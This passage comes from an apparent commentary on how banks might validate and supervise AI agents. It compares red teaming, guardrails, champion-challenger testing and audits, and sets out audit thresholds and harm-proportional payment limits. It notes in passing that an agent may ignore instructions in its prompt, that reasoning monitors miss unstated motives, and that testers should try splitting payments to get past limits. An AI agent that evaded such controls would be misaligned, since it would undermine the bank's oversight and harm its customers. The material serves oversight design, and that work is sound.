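| Red teaming (deliberate attacks by testers) | A successful attack that the bank can't block | How often real attackers would succeed |
| Guardrails (filters on inputs and outputs) | A forbidden request or output that gets through | Whether permitted outputs are correct |
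| Champion-challenger (running a second model in parallel) | Disagreements in which the first model proves to be wrong | Mistakes that both models make |
| Reading the model's reasoning | A stated plan to break a rule | Motives that the reasoning leaves out |

Champion-challenger testing looks closest to a backtest because it compares two outputs for every case, but the second output is another system's answer rather than an observed outcome. Suppose an agent is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases, and the challenger makes the same mistake in 250 of them. The comparison can't reveal those 250 errors because the two outputs agree. If the challenger is also wrong in 250 cases that the agent got right, reviewers will see 500 disagreements, and the agent will be right in half of them.

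Hsu is right that a VaR-style backtest doesn't carry over to generated text, but his claim is too broad if he means that the statistics of validation don't carry over either. An eval still needs a representative sample and a reliable grader, and it must account for chance.

His own example of an agent shows why. He urges supervisors to focus on outcomes rather than processes, and describes a high-school student who let ChatGPT pick small-company shares, starting with $100. After nine weeks the portfolio was up 26.9%, compared with 4.8% for an index of small companies. Hsu uses the case to show what agents can do, not as proof of skill, and it would be poor proof. If the gap between the portfolio and the index has a standard deviation of 60% a year, which is plausible for a few small shares, its standard deviation over nine weeks is

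60% × √(9/52) = 25 percentage points

The 22-point lead is smaller than that. A supervisor who judged this agent by its outcome would mostly be judging luck.

Hsu also asks whether AI is a model, software or a service bought from a vendor, since banks manage each under separate rules. ChatGPT has features of all three. He warns that a bad classification can go unnoticed until it causes damage, as when investors before 2008 treated all AAA-rated securities as similarly safe. Banks can fit AI into the existing frameworks, combine those frameworks for each use, or build a new one. Hsu leaves open which is best, but the choice matters for validation because each framework defines failure differently.

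### The agent as a model

The best argument for extending the model guidance is that it already describes most of what a sceptical validator wants, though none of it is compulsory. It recommends review by independent experts with enough standing to force changes, and it describes performance thresholds that, if breached, may lead to a model being adjusted or redeveloped. It also advises banks to validate vendor products even when the vendor withholds the code and data, as suppliers of language models usually do. Its term "aggregate risk" covers risk from models that share data or assumptions, as ten agents built on the same language model would.

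With a threshold, a bank can also state in advance what would count as failure. Suppose it accepts failures in up to 1% of cases, and experts audit 1,000 cases chosen at random. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would have four or fewer failures 2.9% of the time, and 16 or more 4.8% of the time. The bank can pass the agent at four or fewer and fail it at 16 or more, with less than a 5% risk of error in either direction. The next table shows how often agents with different true failure rates would pass, fail or fall in between, assuming independent cases.

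| True failure rate | Pass (0–4) | Unresolved (5–15) | Fail (16 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 44% | 56% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 3% | 92% | 5% |
| 2% | under 0.1% | 15% | 85% |
| 3% | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

An agent that is twice as good as required still gets an "unresolved" result more often than not. The Basel Committee faced the same difficulty with VaR and put the burden of proof on the bank in the yellow zone. If a bank applies the same rule to its agents, the agent's owner has to pay for a larger audit, planned in advance, or accept restrictions in the meantime. Without such a rule, an agent with an unresolved result will tend to stay in use.

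The main objection to this test is that it needs a stable system and an agreed definition of failure. When the vendor updates the model, the 1,000 audited cases come from the old version. The experts may also disagree about which credit memos failed. Agents can also work in networks, where validating each one separately may miss errors that arise from their interactions.

### The agent as an operational risk

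An agent that pays the wrong person looks more like a failed process than a wrong forecast, and banks already manage failed processes as operational risk. The OCC partly shares this view. It tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, because AI can add to operational, compliance and credit risks that banks already have to control. Managing agent failures as operational risk suits networks of agents, since an investigator can trace a loss through every system involved without first deciding which one was the model.

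Loss records are a weaker basis for deciding whether to deploy an agent. They arrive late, leave out harm that only customers bear, and can look good simply because a rare, large loss hasn't happened yet.

A bank can get evidence faster by running a drill with a deliberately faulty agent in a copy of its systems. Suppose an update makes the agent send replacement cards to old addresses at a rate of 200 an hour. If staff take three hours to notice and another hour to suspend it, 800 customers are affected, and a bank that had decided to tolerate no more than 400 would fail. The bank can repeat the drill until the result is reliable. However, the drill measures only how well the bank contains a fault, so a bank could pass with an agent that makes small mistakes every day.

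### The agent as a member of staff

Hsu mentions a third idea, borrowing from how companies manage employees. Allwork.Space's *Global Regulators Push Banks To Treat AI Agents More Like Synthetic Employees* (2026) has this idea in its headline, but the request it reports is for clearer safeguards on high-risk actions.

There is a good case for supervising AI agents the way banks supervise staff. Banks give new staff limited authority, have a colleague approve large payments, review samples of their work and take authority away from people who misuse it, all without backtesting everything a loan officer says. This approach fits agents whose work has no single correct answer. It also suggests a practical standard: an agent fails if it does worse than the staff it would replace, on the same mix of cases and under the same audit.

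But the comparison fails when an agent handles far more cases than an employee. Suppose reviewers check the first 100 cases from each and find no errors, so the upper bound on each error rate is about 3%. That allows up to 150 errors a year for an employee who handles 5,000 cases a year, but up to 150 a day for an agent that handles 5,000 a day.

Employees also tend to misunderstand different things. If 100 employees each independently have a 1% chance of misreading a new refund rule, on average one gets it wrong, and the chance that more than five do is about 0.05%. If one agent does all the work and has the same 1% chance of misreading the rule, there is a 1% chance that every case that depends on it goes wrong. The average number of errors is the same, but the bank with the agent is much more likely to have widespread errors.

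Unlike an employee's record, an agent's record may also describe a different system from the one now in use, if the vendor has changed the model. A bank that uses this approach would need to put the agent back on probation after each material update, which it would rarely do with an employee.

### Limits in proportion to harm

The remaining approach restricts an agent's actions according to the damage it could do. It is closest to the OCC's main principle. The model guidance also includes a version of this approach, in which a bank that must use a model before validation is complete can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely.

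Its great advantage is that it works when evidence is scarce. Suppose an agent makes m payments a day, each of at most L dollars, and has made n checked payments without a serious error. With 95% confidence, its error rate is below 3/n, so the average daily loss is below m × L × 3/n. If the bank can tolerate an average loss of B a day, the highest limit it can justify is

L = B × n ÷ (3 × m)

The table applies this to an agent that makes 1,000 payments a day for a bank that tolerates an average loss of $1,000 a day.

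| Payments checked without an error | Highest limit per payment | Loss if every payment in a day is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | $100 | $100,000 |
| 3,000 | $1,000 | $1 million |
| 30,000 | $10,000 | $10 million |

The agent's authority grows with the evidence and falls back when an update makes the old record unreliable. The last column shows why a limit on each payment isn't enough. The formula controls the average loss, but one fault could affect every payment on the same day, so the bank also needs a cap on the daily total. The bank should also be careful about raising the limit, because a clean record on $100 payments is weak evidence about $10,000 payments, which are more attractive to fraudsters.

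Failure is easier to define here than under the other approaches. If the payment software is supposed to block transfers above $1,000, a single such transfer shows that the control has failed, whatever the sample size. A tester can try thousands of forbidden transfers in an afternoon without waiting for results from customers. The software has to enforce the limit outside the agent's reach, because the agent may ignore an instruction in its prompt. Testers should also try splitting one large payment into several small ones.

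Limits work less well for harm that can't be counted in dollars. A bank can cap the size of a refund, but the only way it can limit the damage from one message that sends a customer's medical details to an employer is to keep those details away from the agent. Limits also don't show whether the agent makes good decisions. An agent that wrongly refused every refund would never exceed its authority, and only an audit of its decisions would reveal the problem.
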